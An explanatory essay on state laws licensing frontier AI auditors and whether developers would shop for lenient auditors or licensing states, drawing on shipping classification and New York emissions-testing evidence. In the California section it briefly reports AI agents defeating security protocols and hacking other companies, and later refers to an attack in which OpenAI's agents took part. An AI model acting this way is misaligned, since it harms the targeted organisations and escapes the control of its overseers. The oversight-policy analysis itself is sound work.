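# Would state-licensed frontier AI auditors lead developers to shop for the most lenient licensing state?

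## State laws on AI auditors and the choices they leave open

An AI auditor is an outside person or organization that checks an AI developer's systems, models or safety practices and reports on them. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require AI companies to hire one, with a law aimed at the companies that train the largest general-purpose models, known as frontier models. The same year, legislators in California, Connecticut and Virginia took up different questions: who may work as an AI auditor, how to tell whether an auditor is competent, and which public body should decide.

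A licensor is a government body that licenses, designates or registers AI auditors. An independent verification organization, or IVO, is an auditor that a government has licensed or designated as competent to assess AI risk. Several states can become licensors at once, and their standards may differ. A company that must undergo an audit, or would gain from passing one, might therefore look for an auditor licensed by a state with lenient standards. Shipping offers a loose precedent, because shipowners have long been able to choose both the flag a ship flies and the private society that certifies it. How far this concern applies to AI depends first on what the state measures require, and those requirements differ more than their shared terms suggest.

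### What an auditor checks and who pays

The word "audit" covers two different jobs. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company followed a rule or kept a promise it had published. In a risk assessment, the auditor studies the model itself to find out, for example, whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats both as forms of third-party assessment. It warns that assessors still struggle to build tests that measure the right thing, and that experts agree on little about which risks matter most or how they would arise.

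AI auditors are usually compared to accountants. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens them to the big firms that sign off on corporate accounts, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. The comparison suits compliance checks better than risk assessment, because accountants work from many settled rules. For AI, the coalition can name only one generally recognized framework for managing risk, a voluntary one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that is under revision.

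The audited company normally pays the auditor. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes evaluators as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them, and lists conflicts of interest among the problems California is now dealing with. Illinois and California both allow this arrangement, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. California also limits IVOs to charging reasonable market rates. The limit on payment is sensible but narrow, because it doesn't stop a company from giving the next year's contract to a different auditor.

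### Illinois: a yearly audit without a license

The Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315), requires audits of large frontier developers. These are companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or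 user.

The Illinois act requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's framework section. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first meets the definition, whichever is later. The detailed wording appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 19, and lawyers' accounts of the signed act match it on the main points. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the same yearly duty, report and power to redact. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives the same start date for audits, one year after the act as a whole takes effect.

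The Illinois amendment requires a third-party auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, though these are not yet settled for AI. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The amendment sets few other requirements for auditors. The audit clause does not require them to hold a license or register with any agency, and it sets no limit on changing auditors from year to year.

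The auditor has a right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, unredacted, though the developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

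The developer redacts the report on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. DLA Piper points out that no provision explicitly gives a state body the right to the unredacted version. Illinois officials may well learn of a company's violations from a report that the company commissioned, paid for and redacted.

Breaking the act can cost a company as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, even in part, without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. These sanctions are real, though modest for companies of this size, but they enforce a standard that the developer has partly written. The developer's framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, the security of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model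 behaves) and the company's internal use of its models, but the act leaves most of the content to the company. If a company promises little in its framework, the auditor has few grounds for finding fault.

### California: two laws and a bill

A 2025 California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), already required large developers to publish safety frameworks. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the people who might check them.

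Senate Bill 813 creates the IVO designation. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write application requirements, criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the audited company's control. Grounds for losing the designation include false statements in audit reports, impaired independence and lapses in cybersecurity. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO reports every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding.

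An earlier draft, quoted in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*, would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission to do this work. The final act instead assigns it to an existing agency with many other duties.

The act states that companies do not have to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI in California. A company might still want an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This is a mild incentive, and its strength will depend on how much weight courts give such audits.

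Assembly Bill 1405 is stricter but requires less of auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must pay an annual fee, supply information about themselves and show their registration number in advertising. They may not audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The agency can remove violators from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General, and the public can report misconduct.

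The legislature weakened AB 1405's independence rules before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to its digest, the final act bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

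California will therefore have two tiers of auditor. Anyone who performs covered audits must register, but registration looks more like a public record with conduct rules attached than a test of skill. Designation as an IVO is optional and does, or at least should, test skill. An analysis of SB 813, prepared for the California Assembly before the bill's final amendments, called IVOs "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum.

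The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) has since moved up the agency's deadlines, requiring it to finish its IVO criteria by May 1, 2027 and its first registry duties by December 1, 2027. Newsom signed the order on September 18 after a series of incidents in which AI agents defeated security protocols and hacked other companies. The order binds only the agency, so the ban on unregistered auditors still takes effect in January 2029, the date set by statute.

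The order also called for advice on whether large developers should have IVOs on site. That advice arrived in November and went well beyond SB 813. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards and that companies be required to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

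On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced AB 1405, introduced a similar bill, AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes the bill's main mechanism as "state-assigned embedded evaluators", who would work inside large frontier developers. The bill would also require developers to assess catastrophic risk before they use a model internally or release it, and to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

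AB 1 sets different thresholds from the Illinois act. It defines a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so a company that spends that much would fall under the strictest rules even if it had almost no revenue. In *RTFB*, a commentary that strongly endorses the bill but expects fixes to its technical problems, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a computing threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. He also reports that the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is a co-sponsor, which happens only a handful of times a year. The bill is in its first week and has not become law.

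### Virginia and Connecticut: a study and a pilot

Virginia has so far only required a study. SB 384 and its companion HB 797 (Virginia General Assembly, *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science*, 2026) direct a legislative commission to evaluate whether the state should develop a framework for IVOs. The commission must consider how large the risks are, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do, and what the framework would cost. If it favors a framework, it must also consider whether the state could license IVOs and whether the Virginia Information Technologies Agency or another agency could run the licensing. The act set a deadline of November 1, 2026 for the commission's report.

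The Transparency Coalition wrote in October that, if the study worked as intended, legislators should be considering a licensing bill in early 2027. It added that the technology industry around Washington could make Virginia a good place for IVO start-ups. Here the coalition treats auditors as an industry that a state might want to attract.

Connecticut's General Assembly moved faster and passed House Bill 5222. Section 47 directs the Department of Consumer Protection to run a multi-year pilot and approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). The state would set safety goals, and the IVOs would develop technical criteria for judging whether an AI product meets them. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass earn a seal of approval and evidentiary support in private civil lawsuits. A policy institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and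 advise on making it permanent and on reciprocity with other states. This account comes from Fathom, a philanthropically funded nonprofit that promotes the IVO model and sponsored SB 813 in California, so its enthusiasm warrants some caution.

Connecticut's incentive looks stronger than California's because it offers evidentiary support to a company that passes. California only makes the audit relevant, which could help or hurt the company. If companies start to want IVO certificates for protection in court, they will also care how hard the certificates are to get.

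### Three choices

"Shopping" can refer to three decisions, and they belong to different people.

Developers choose their own auditors. From 2028, a developer in Illinois can hire any competent third party that has no financial tie to the developer, and can hire a different one the next year. Using this freedom to find a lenient auditor is called auditor shopping, regardless of who licensed the auditor.

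Auditors choose which states to seek licenses from. A firm in Chicago could apply for California's designation, one of Connecticut's five places, or both. If states' requirements differ, some auditors will hold less demanding licenses than others. Licensor shopping occurs when a developer picks an auditor because a lenient state licensed that auditor.

The developer also chooses where to do business, which affects whether it must be audited at all. The Illinois act covers deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, as well as developing one there. A company could move every employee to Texas and still have to undergo a yearly audit under the act. To avoid the audit, it would have to keep its models out of Illinois and give up its customers there.

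Licensor shopping and auditor shopping are different problems, though both end with a company getting a lenient audit. If a single body licensed every AI auditor in the country, as a federal discussion draft proposes, a developer could not shop for a licensor but could still hire the licensed firm with a reputation for asking few questions. If instead five states issued licenses of very different quality, but the state requiring the audit assigned an auditor to each developer, the developer could not shop for either. A lenient licensor could still do harm in that case by letting incompetent firms into the pool of auditors, even though no developer had sought it out.

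Under state laws as they stand in December 2026, the immediate problem is developers shopping for lenient auditors, rather than for lenient licensing states. Illinois requires an audit but doesn't require the auditor to be licensed. California and Connecticut license auditors through IVO designation, but don't require companies to use them. Auditors who want to check compliance with California law will have to join California's registry, even if they have registered in a more lenient state. No state yet requires companies to be audited by a licensed auditor, and until one does, a lenient license is worth little to a developer outside the state that issued it.

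Developers could soon need licensed auditors if California followed the November advice and required audits by designated IVOs of the developer's choosing. Licensor shopping would still require recognition, meaning one jurisdiction's acceptance of a license, audit or certificate issued under another's rules. Without it, an easy license from elsewhere would not meet California's requirement. Under the ASSURE Act, by contrast, the state assigns evaluators, so developers can't choose them.

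### The counterparts in shipping

Merchant shipping has similar roles under different names. A ship's flag state is the country that registers the ship and whose law governs it. Some countries keep an open registry, which accepts owners with little or no other tie to the country. A classification society is a private body that sets technical rules for ships, surveys them and certifies that they comply. When a flag state authorizes a society to inspect and certify ships on its behalf, the society becomes a recognized organization. Members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) classify most of the world's cargo tonnage.

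A shipowner can change classification societies as well as flags. Moving a ship from one society to another is called a class transfer, or class hopping when the owner does it to escape the old society's demands. The main outside check is port state control, under which a country may inspect and detain foreign ships that enter its ports.

| In shipping | In AI auditing | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | Developer | Needs the certificate or audit, and pays for it |
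| Classification society | AI auditor | Inspects and reports |
| Flag state | Licensor | Authorizes the inspector |
| Port state | State where people use the model | Bears some of the risk if the inspection was poor |

The top two rows fit well because in both trades a private firm inspects the customer that pays it, and that customer can switch to another firm.

The port state row fits less neatly. A port state can send its own inspectors aboard. Illinois, under its act, receives a redacted report.

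The flag state row is the loosest of the four. A shipowner deals with the flag state directly, and by choosing a flag also chooses much of the law that will govern the ship. A developer has a licensor only through the licensed auditor it hires, and the license governs the auditor's conduct, not the developer's models. A developer can therefore leave a licensor more easily than a shipowner can leave a flag, because it need only change auditors, but it gains less by leaving. A developer that hires an auditor with a Connecticut license remains subject to the Illinois act for as long as it offers its models in Illinois.

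## The case that lenient licensors would win the business

Suppose that several states license AI auditors and that each state accepts the others' licenses. A developer can then hire an auditor from any of them. On the pessimistic view, developers will favor auditors from the state with the weakest requirements, stricter states' auditors will lose clients, and some of those states will relax their standards to win the work back. Ordinary financial incentives for developers, auditors and licensors would be enough to cause this, even if nobody were corrupt.

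Writers on AI audits have mostly argued for parts of this case. Several object to developers choosing and paying their own auditors, and one group of researchers has warned about competition among the bodies that credential auditors. Together these parts make a serious argument, though the part about licensing states is weaker than the rest.

### The developer pays, chooses and can leave

Under most IVO proposals, the developer selects and pays its own certifier. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a "key design flaw", because an IVO that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient with them. The proposals it criticizes include Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the US House in July 2026 and would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs.

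The problem is much older than AI. In *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, McAllister (2012) conceded that auditors hired by the companies they audit had contributed to the savings and loan crisis and the collapse of Enron. Her concession carries some weight because she wanted government agencies to rely more on private verifiers. To address the problem, she argued that agencies must take on the job of "auditing the auditors", with rules on who may serve as a verifier, how companies select one and how the verifier does the work.

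An AI auditor that displeases a developer can lose both its fee and its future access to the models, staff and internal documents, which the developer controls. Without that access, it may have nothing to evaluate. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, overlook recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and cannot remove the threat of losing future access. He illustrates his argument with an invented story about a brother and sister, not a real case of an evaluator softening a report.

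AI evaluators do depend on the developers they investigate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident, an attack in which OpenAI's agents took part. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators ran a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. None of this suggests that METR went easy on OpenAI, but thorough work on frontier models is expensive, and the company under investigation is often the cheapest source of what the investigator needs.

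An auditor can be lenient without issuing a false report by agreeing to examine less. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes this complaint about an accord on AI safeguards that the White House released on September 29. The accord calls for outside assessments without defining who may conduct them or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigor, and a customer might mistake a favorable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would probably profit from stricter rules, but the accord does have the gap she describes.

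A shortage of auditors may protect them from pressure by developers for a while. In 2025 Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the expertise to certify AI developers under SB 813 as it then stood, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). When auditors are few and busy, a developer can't easily punish one for a harsh report. But few developers are large enough to fall under the Illinois act, and an auditor that specializes in frontier models could lose much of its income by losing a single client.

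### What a licensing state would gain

The shortage of auditors could also lead licensors to lower their standards. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) observed that demand for AI audits far exceeded the supply of people able to do them, and expected more organizations to start certification programs. Those organizations would compete to train, credential and oversee auditors, and the profit motive could lead them to cut quality to work faster and charge less. In *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*, Faveri and Auld (2023) had already raised the same possibility for competition among auditors.

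The 2024 article comes closest to an argument about the licensors of AI auditors, but its examples are private associations that sell certificates, such as the International Association of Privacy Professionals. State governments don't depend on course fees, so the argument applies to them only if they have some other reason to want more licensees.

Fees are a weak motive for lenient licensing under current US measures. An earlier 2026 version of SB 813 would have let the planned state commission charge applicants and IVOs, but only to offset its costs, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Illinois and New York make large developers pay assessments that help fund their regimes, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A developer owes these because it falls under the state's law, whichever auditor it hires, so neither state could collect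 more by making auditors' licenses easier to get. An agency that depends on its licensees for part of its budget might still hesitate to drive them away. Shipping, where registries compete for owners, offers a better test of the fee motive than US law does so far.

Building a local industry is a more likely motive. Senator McNerney's office promoted SB 813 as a bill that would cement California's position as a global leader in AI innovation, and the Transparency Coalition has described Virginia as a promising home for IVO start-ups. Once a state has an audit industry, the employers in it will want their license to stay cheap and widely useful. But a state could also pursue that industry with a demanding license that clients respect, so standards could rise or fall.

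On the pessimistic view, the deciding factor is that the licensing state keeps the jobs while people elsewhere bear most of the harm from a weak audit. Connecticut has about 1 percent of the U.S. population, so if a model certified there contributed to a cyberattack that hurt people evenly across the country, Connecticut residents would suffer about 1 percent of the damage. Californians would suffer about 12 percent, which gives California more reason to guard against weak audits, although it also has more AI companies to please.

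Faveri and Auld recall an extreme case of harm to people who had no say in choosing the auditor or writing the code it applied. The Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers. TÜV India had audited the facility against a code of conduct that did not cover structural soundness, which left questions of legal liability unanswered.

The EU's AI Act may lead developers to shop among governments, though this is so far only a forecast. Under the act, member states run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop or test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that some developers may be drawn to the sandboxes they perceive as less stringent. The act also empowers the European Commission to ensure that participation is "mutually and uniformly recognised" across the Union.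 Uniform recognition is sensible if the sandboxes are equally good, but if they aren't, it makes the easiest one more attractive, because a company gets the same recognition there as anywhere else.

### A worked example with invented figures

A developer gains more from leniency when more places accept the audit result. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for real audits.

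Suppose a safety certificate is worth $100 million to a developer in sales and legal protection if every market accepts it. An adverse finding costs the developer $50 million in repairs, delay and bad publicity, but the developer still gets its certificate afterward. A strict auditor makes such a finding with probability 0.4 and a lenient auditor with probability 0.1. Both charge the same fee, and every market accepts the strict auditor's certificate.

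The strict route has an expected value, in millions of dollars, of

100 − (0.4 × 50) = 80.

For the lenient route, let *r* be the share of the market, by value, that accepts the lenient auditor's certificate. The expected value is

100*r* − (0.1 × 50) = 100*r* − 5.

The lenient route pays better only if 100*r* − 5 is greater than 80, which means that *r* must exceed 0.85.

| Auditor | Share of market accepting the certificate | Expected penalty from later checks ($ million) | Expected value ($ million) |
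|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Lenient | 1 | 0 | 95 |
| Lenient | 0.85 | 0 | 80 |
| Lenient | 0.7 | 0 | 65 |
| Lenient | 1 | 20 | 75 |

Choosing the lenient auditor saves the developer $15 million in expected adverse findings, because it lowers the probability of a $50 million finding by 0.3. The developer should therefore be willing to give up to $15 million worth of the market in exchange. On these figures, a single state with a fifth of the market could make the lenient route less profitable than the strict one by refusing the certificate, because *r* would fall to 0.8 and the lenient route would yield only $75 million.

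The threshold depends heavily on how much an adverse finding would cost the developer. If it cost $200 million, perhaps because it delayed a major release, the lenient auditor would save the developer $60 million and the threshold would fall to 0.4. Most of the market could then reject the lenient certificate and the developer would still prefer it. Refusal by a few states is therefore a good deterrent when a lenient auditor would save the developer little, but a poor one when the savings are large.

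Mutual recognition of licenses pushes *r* in the other direction. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield imagined cities that license private regulators for delivery drones, and suggested that cities could conceivably recognize one another's licenses. This would spare drone companies and their regulators much duplicated paperwork. It would also bring *r* close to 1, where the lenient route yields 95 and the strict route 80.

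Even then, a state where people use the model could change the developer's choice by checking the model itself. Suppose these checks impose an expected penalty only on developers with weak audits. The lenient route then yields $95 million minus that expected penalty, so the strict auditor becomes the better choice if the expected penalty is above $15 million. A 10 percent chance of losing $200 million in business would be enough, since the expected penalty would be $20 million. Illinois's top fine of $3 million would not be enough, even if the developer were certain to pay it.

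The example understates the appeal of strict auditors because it leaves out the benefits of an adverse finding, which can save the developer from a lawsuit or a disaster. A company that expected to pay for all the harm its models caused might gladly hire the strictest auditor available. The argument that lenient licensors would win therefore depends on harm the company does not expect to pay for.

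### Competition among emissions testers in New York

The example assumes that some auditors will be lenient in order to win clients. The best evidence for this among comparable private inspectors comes from car emissions tests. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State from 2007 through 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so stations could compete by passing cars but not on price. Many had good reason to pass them because they also did repairs, and a customer's future repairs were worth far more than the test fee. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the following year.

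Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.089 points higher after they controlled for mileage, make and model, model year, test year and neighborhood.

Because 93 percent of cars passed anyway, an extra 0.07 points meant that, for each extra rival, about one in every hundred cars that should have failed got through. The researchers estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. They call the estimate conservative, partly because drivers will travel well beyond two blocks for a better result.

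One concern is that busy areas differ from quiet ones in ways unrelated to leniency. The researchers had several good checks on this. For example, some stations tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a utility, so they had no customers to lose. Pass rates at those stations did not rise significantly with the number of rivals nearby.

Another check compared cars that faced different test rules. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets indicators that show whether the computer has had time to check the car. The rules let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 pass with two of these indicators unset, and newer cars with only one, so erasing codes worked better on the older cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones, which is hard to explain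 unless mechanics were manipulating tests.

New stations responded to competition the most. Each extra rival raised their pass rates by 0.22 points more than those of established stations. This is discouraging for AI auditing, where nearly every firm will be a newcomer.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot definitively show causation, since nobody assigned rivals to stations at random. Unlike the testing stations, AI auditors can compete on price, which reduces some of the pressure to be lenient, and a frontier audit will attract far more outside attention than a car test. But an AI auditor depends more heavily on each client than a garage does, and existing tests show a frontier model's risks less plainly than a car's computer shows its faults. The study also doesn't support a gap as wide as the one between 0.4 and 0.1 in the worked example.

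Every station in the study held its license from New York, which actively enforced its rules. In 2010 the state conducted nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, reaching every station at least once, and it revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Stations with more rivals still passed more cars. The study is therefore good evidence that auditor shopping, where customers choose among inspectors, can weaken inspections. It offers no direct evidence of licensor shopping, because there was only one licensor. Experiments that assign auditors to companies can isolate the effect of customer choice more cleanly than a comparison of neighborhoods can.

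### When a lenient certificate keeps its value

A certificate from an auditor with a reputation for leniency ought to be worth less. If customers, insurers and courts discount it, the developer gains little from it, and auditors have a reason to be strict. In the worked example, a universally accepted lenient certificate is a bad choice only if the discount exceeds 15 percent. BSA, a software industry group that criticized SB 813, bases part of its case on a similar idea, that the credibility of verification depends on the quality of the organizations that perform it.

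In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose that licensed private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because the government would test their results and could suspend or revoke the licenses of those that fall short. They acknowledge that this works only if the government has the expertise to judge outcomes and the regulators believe the threat. A licensor that wants to attract auditors may lack that expertise and be reluctant to revoke licenses.

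Reputation also works only if outsiders can tell good audits from bad ones. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) complained that outsiders cannot independently distinguish excellent safety practices at AI companies from mediocre ones. If that is right, they will struggle to judge auditors too, since they rarely see what an auditor missed. In Illinois, the public will see only a summary and a redacted report.

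Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, but *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers that cannot see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the safety controls they claim. It adds that the market for cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. If AI insurance develops as slowly, a lenient auditor could do a great deal of business before insurers can judge the risks well.

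The reply fails more completely when the law gives every certificate the same legal effect. Under the version of SB 813 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in 2025, a developer could defeat most claims for injury or property damage by showing that a designated organization had certified its model at the time. The organization's reputation would not have affected that defense as long as the organization kept its designation. The committee objected in its analysis that immunity forces injured people to bear losses they are not responsible for. By July 2026, the defense was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

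Under the act that Newsom signed, an injured person's lawyer can attack a lenient auditor in court, so developers have some reason to care about an auditor's reputation. New York's drivers had no such reason, because a pass from a lenient garage kept a car on the road for as long as a pass from a strict one.

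## The case that competition among licensors and auditors would raise standards

Fathom and Gillian Hadfield, an economist and law professor at Johns Hopkins University, also want AI auditors to compete for developers' business. They think competition can raise standards if a government judges the auditors by results. An auditor that approved dangerous models would lose its license, so auditors would have to win clients by being cheaper or quicker, or by inventing better tests. Hadfield calls this a regulatory market. She developed the AI version with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is one of the companies this market would regulate.

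### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield explains regulatory markets using the example of a factory smokestack in *Private Governance*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with her and Fathom's Andrew Freedman. Under old-style regulation, the government tells the factory which pollution scrubber to install. Under performance-based regulation, it limits emissions and lets the factory decide how to comply. A regulatory market adds independent firms that specialize in meeting the limit. The government licenses firms that can show their methods work, and the factory must hire one of them.

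*Regulatory Markets* applies this to the risk that a frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government announces a date by which developers must hire a licensed red-teaming firm, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts decides which firms to license. An applicant's testing must justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks won't get the model to help terrorists produce listed toxins. The panel decides what "high confidence" means, re-examines license holders, and adds more specific measures as the science improves. It can suspend, revoke, or attach conditions to a license.

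Elected governments would decide how much risk the public should bear, and private firms would work out how to test for it. Hadfield and Clark complain, fairly, that governments are poor at inventing testing technology and that developers currently set their own pass marks.

Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes a version that is voluntary for developers and divides the work much as Connecticut's pilot does. The public would have a say in the state's safety goals. Developers would lose their "gold standard" seal if their models no longer met the standard, and IVOs would lose their licenses if they failed to stay independent of industry. Fathom also wants IVOs to lose their licenses for poor results. It praised the federal FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a verifier's license when its work fails in practice.

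### Why a strict certificate might be worth more

Business customers could reward developers for choosing strict auditors. Hadfield gives the example of a company that won't use a chatbot for customer service because it might make things up. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written while he was a fellow at Fathom, Ball (2025) expects developers to rely heavily on their reputations when they sell to companies, especially in regulated industries. A trusted certificate would help them win these customers.

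Fathom's favorite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark appears on electrical goods. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, points out in AI Frontiers that people who buy a toaster want honest testing because it is usually their own kitchen that would burn, whereas much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who didn't buy it. A bank choosing an AI customer-service agent will care whether the agent invents refund policies, but much less whether the underlying model could help a stranger attack a hospital.

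Insurers have a more direct reason to care about audit standards, because they pay for some of the harm. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that insurers now have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk, and that independent verification would let a market for insuring that risk develop. Weil would go further and have insurers do the auditing.

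In court, a certificate could help a developer show that it met its duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. A court could give more weight to a certificate from a demanding auditor. Freedman favors lawsuits as the incentive because developers would then seek certification for the risks they expect to be sued over. If the leading labs think nobody will sue them over some risk, he says, a certificate covering it is worthless to them. That is sensible for everyday harms but a serious weakness for catastrophes, which a developer may consider too unlikely to worry about or too large to pay for in full.

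### Drivers' licenses and shared lists

Fathom's *The Solution to the Preemption vs Patchwork Debate* proposes a way to avoid fifty different rulebooks. Each state would run its own licensing process and recognize the outcomes and standards set in other states, as states do with drivers' licenses. A developer certified in one state would not have to start again in the next, and the country would get something like a national standard without an act of Congress.

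The comparison to drivers' licenses omits the rule that stops drivers from shopping for the easiest road test. States generally issue licenses only to their own residents, and people who move must get a new one. A developer could hire an auditor licensed in any state, unless the states agreed on a similar restriction. Drivers must also obey the speed limits of whatever state they are driving in, whereas Fathom would have states recognize one another's standards as well as their results.

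Hadfield and Clark's main example is safer. They imagine seven private auditors that check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three countries decide for themselves which auditors to license:

| Auditors | Method | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Check the training data | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
| 4 to 6 | Run statistical tests on the system in use | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
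| 7 | Ask panels of people to judge test cases | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

A company that hires auditor 4 can sell in all three countries, while one that hires auditor 7 must give up Country B or pay for a second auditor. The companies avoid much of the duplication that worries Fathom, but Country A can't force its choices on the other countries. If it licensed an incompetent auditor, that auditor's clients would gain access only to Country A.

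Leniency could still spread by persuasion. Hadfield and Clark expect that a company using auditor 7 might lobby Country B to license that auditor. They also suggest that a poorer country could benefit from relying on checks others had made. A small US state might well do the same.

On the podcast, Hadfield described an existing consortium that falls between the two designs. About five countries, including the United States and Canada, oversee quality control at medical device companies. Each country keeps its own standard, but they share a list of approved auditors, and one audit gives a company access to all their markets. This is a better model for the states than drivers' licenses because the members have to agree on who may audit. So far, Connecticut has asked only for advice on reciprocity.

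### What several licensors would add

Ball gives good reasons to license several auditors. Competition would curb the tendency of rules to grow more complex and expensive. Auditors could try new methods, such as AI agents that monitor a developer's compliance. Some could specialize, for instance in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. But the case for several licensors needs other arguments, because a single federal licensor could provide all of these benefits by approving several firms. Ball would prefer the federal government to run his scheme.

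Fathom argues that states could borrow from one another's expertise and experiments. One state might station auditors inside companies while another tested finished models, and a third could copy whichever approach worked better. These experiments are promising for common problems, such as chatbots that encourage teenagers to harm themselves, but they are harder to run on frontier models because developers sell the same model nationwide. If a model certified in both Connecticut and California causes less harm than expected, it is hard to tell which state's rules were responsible.

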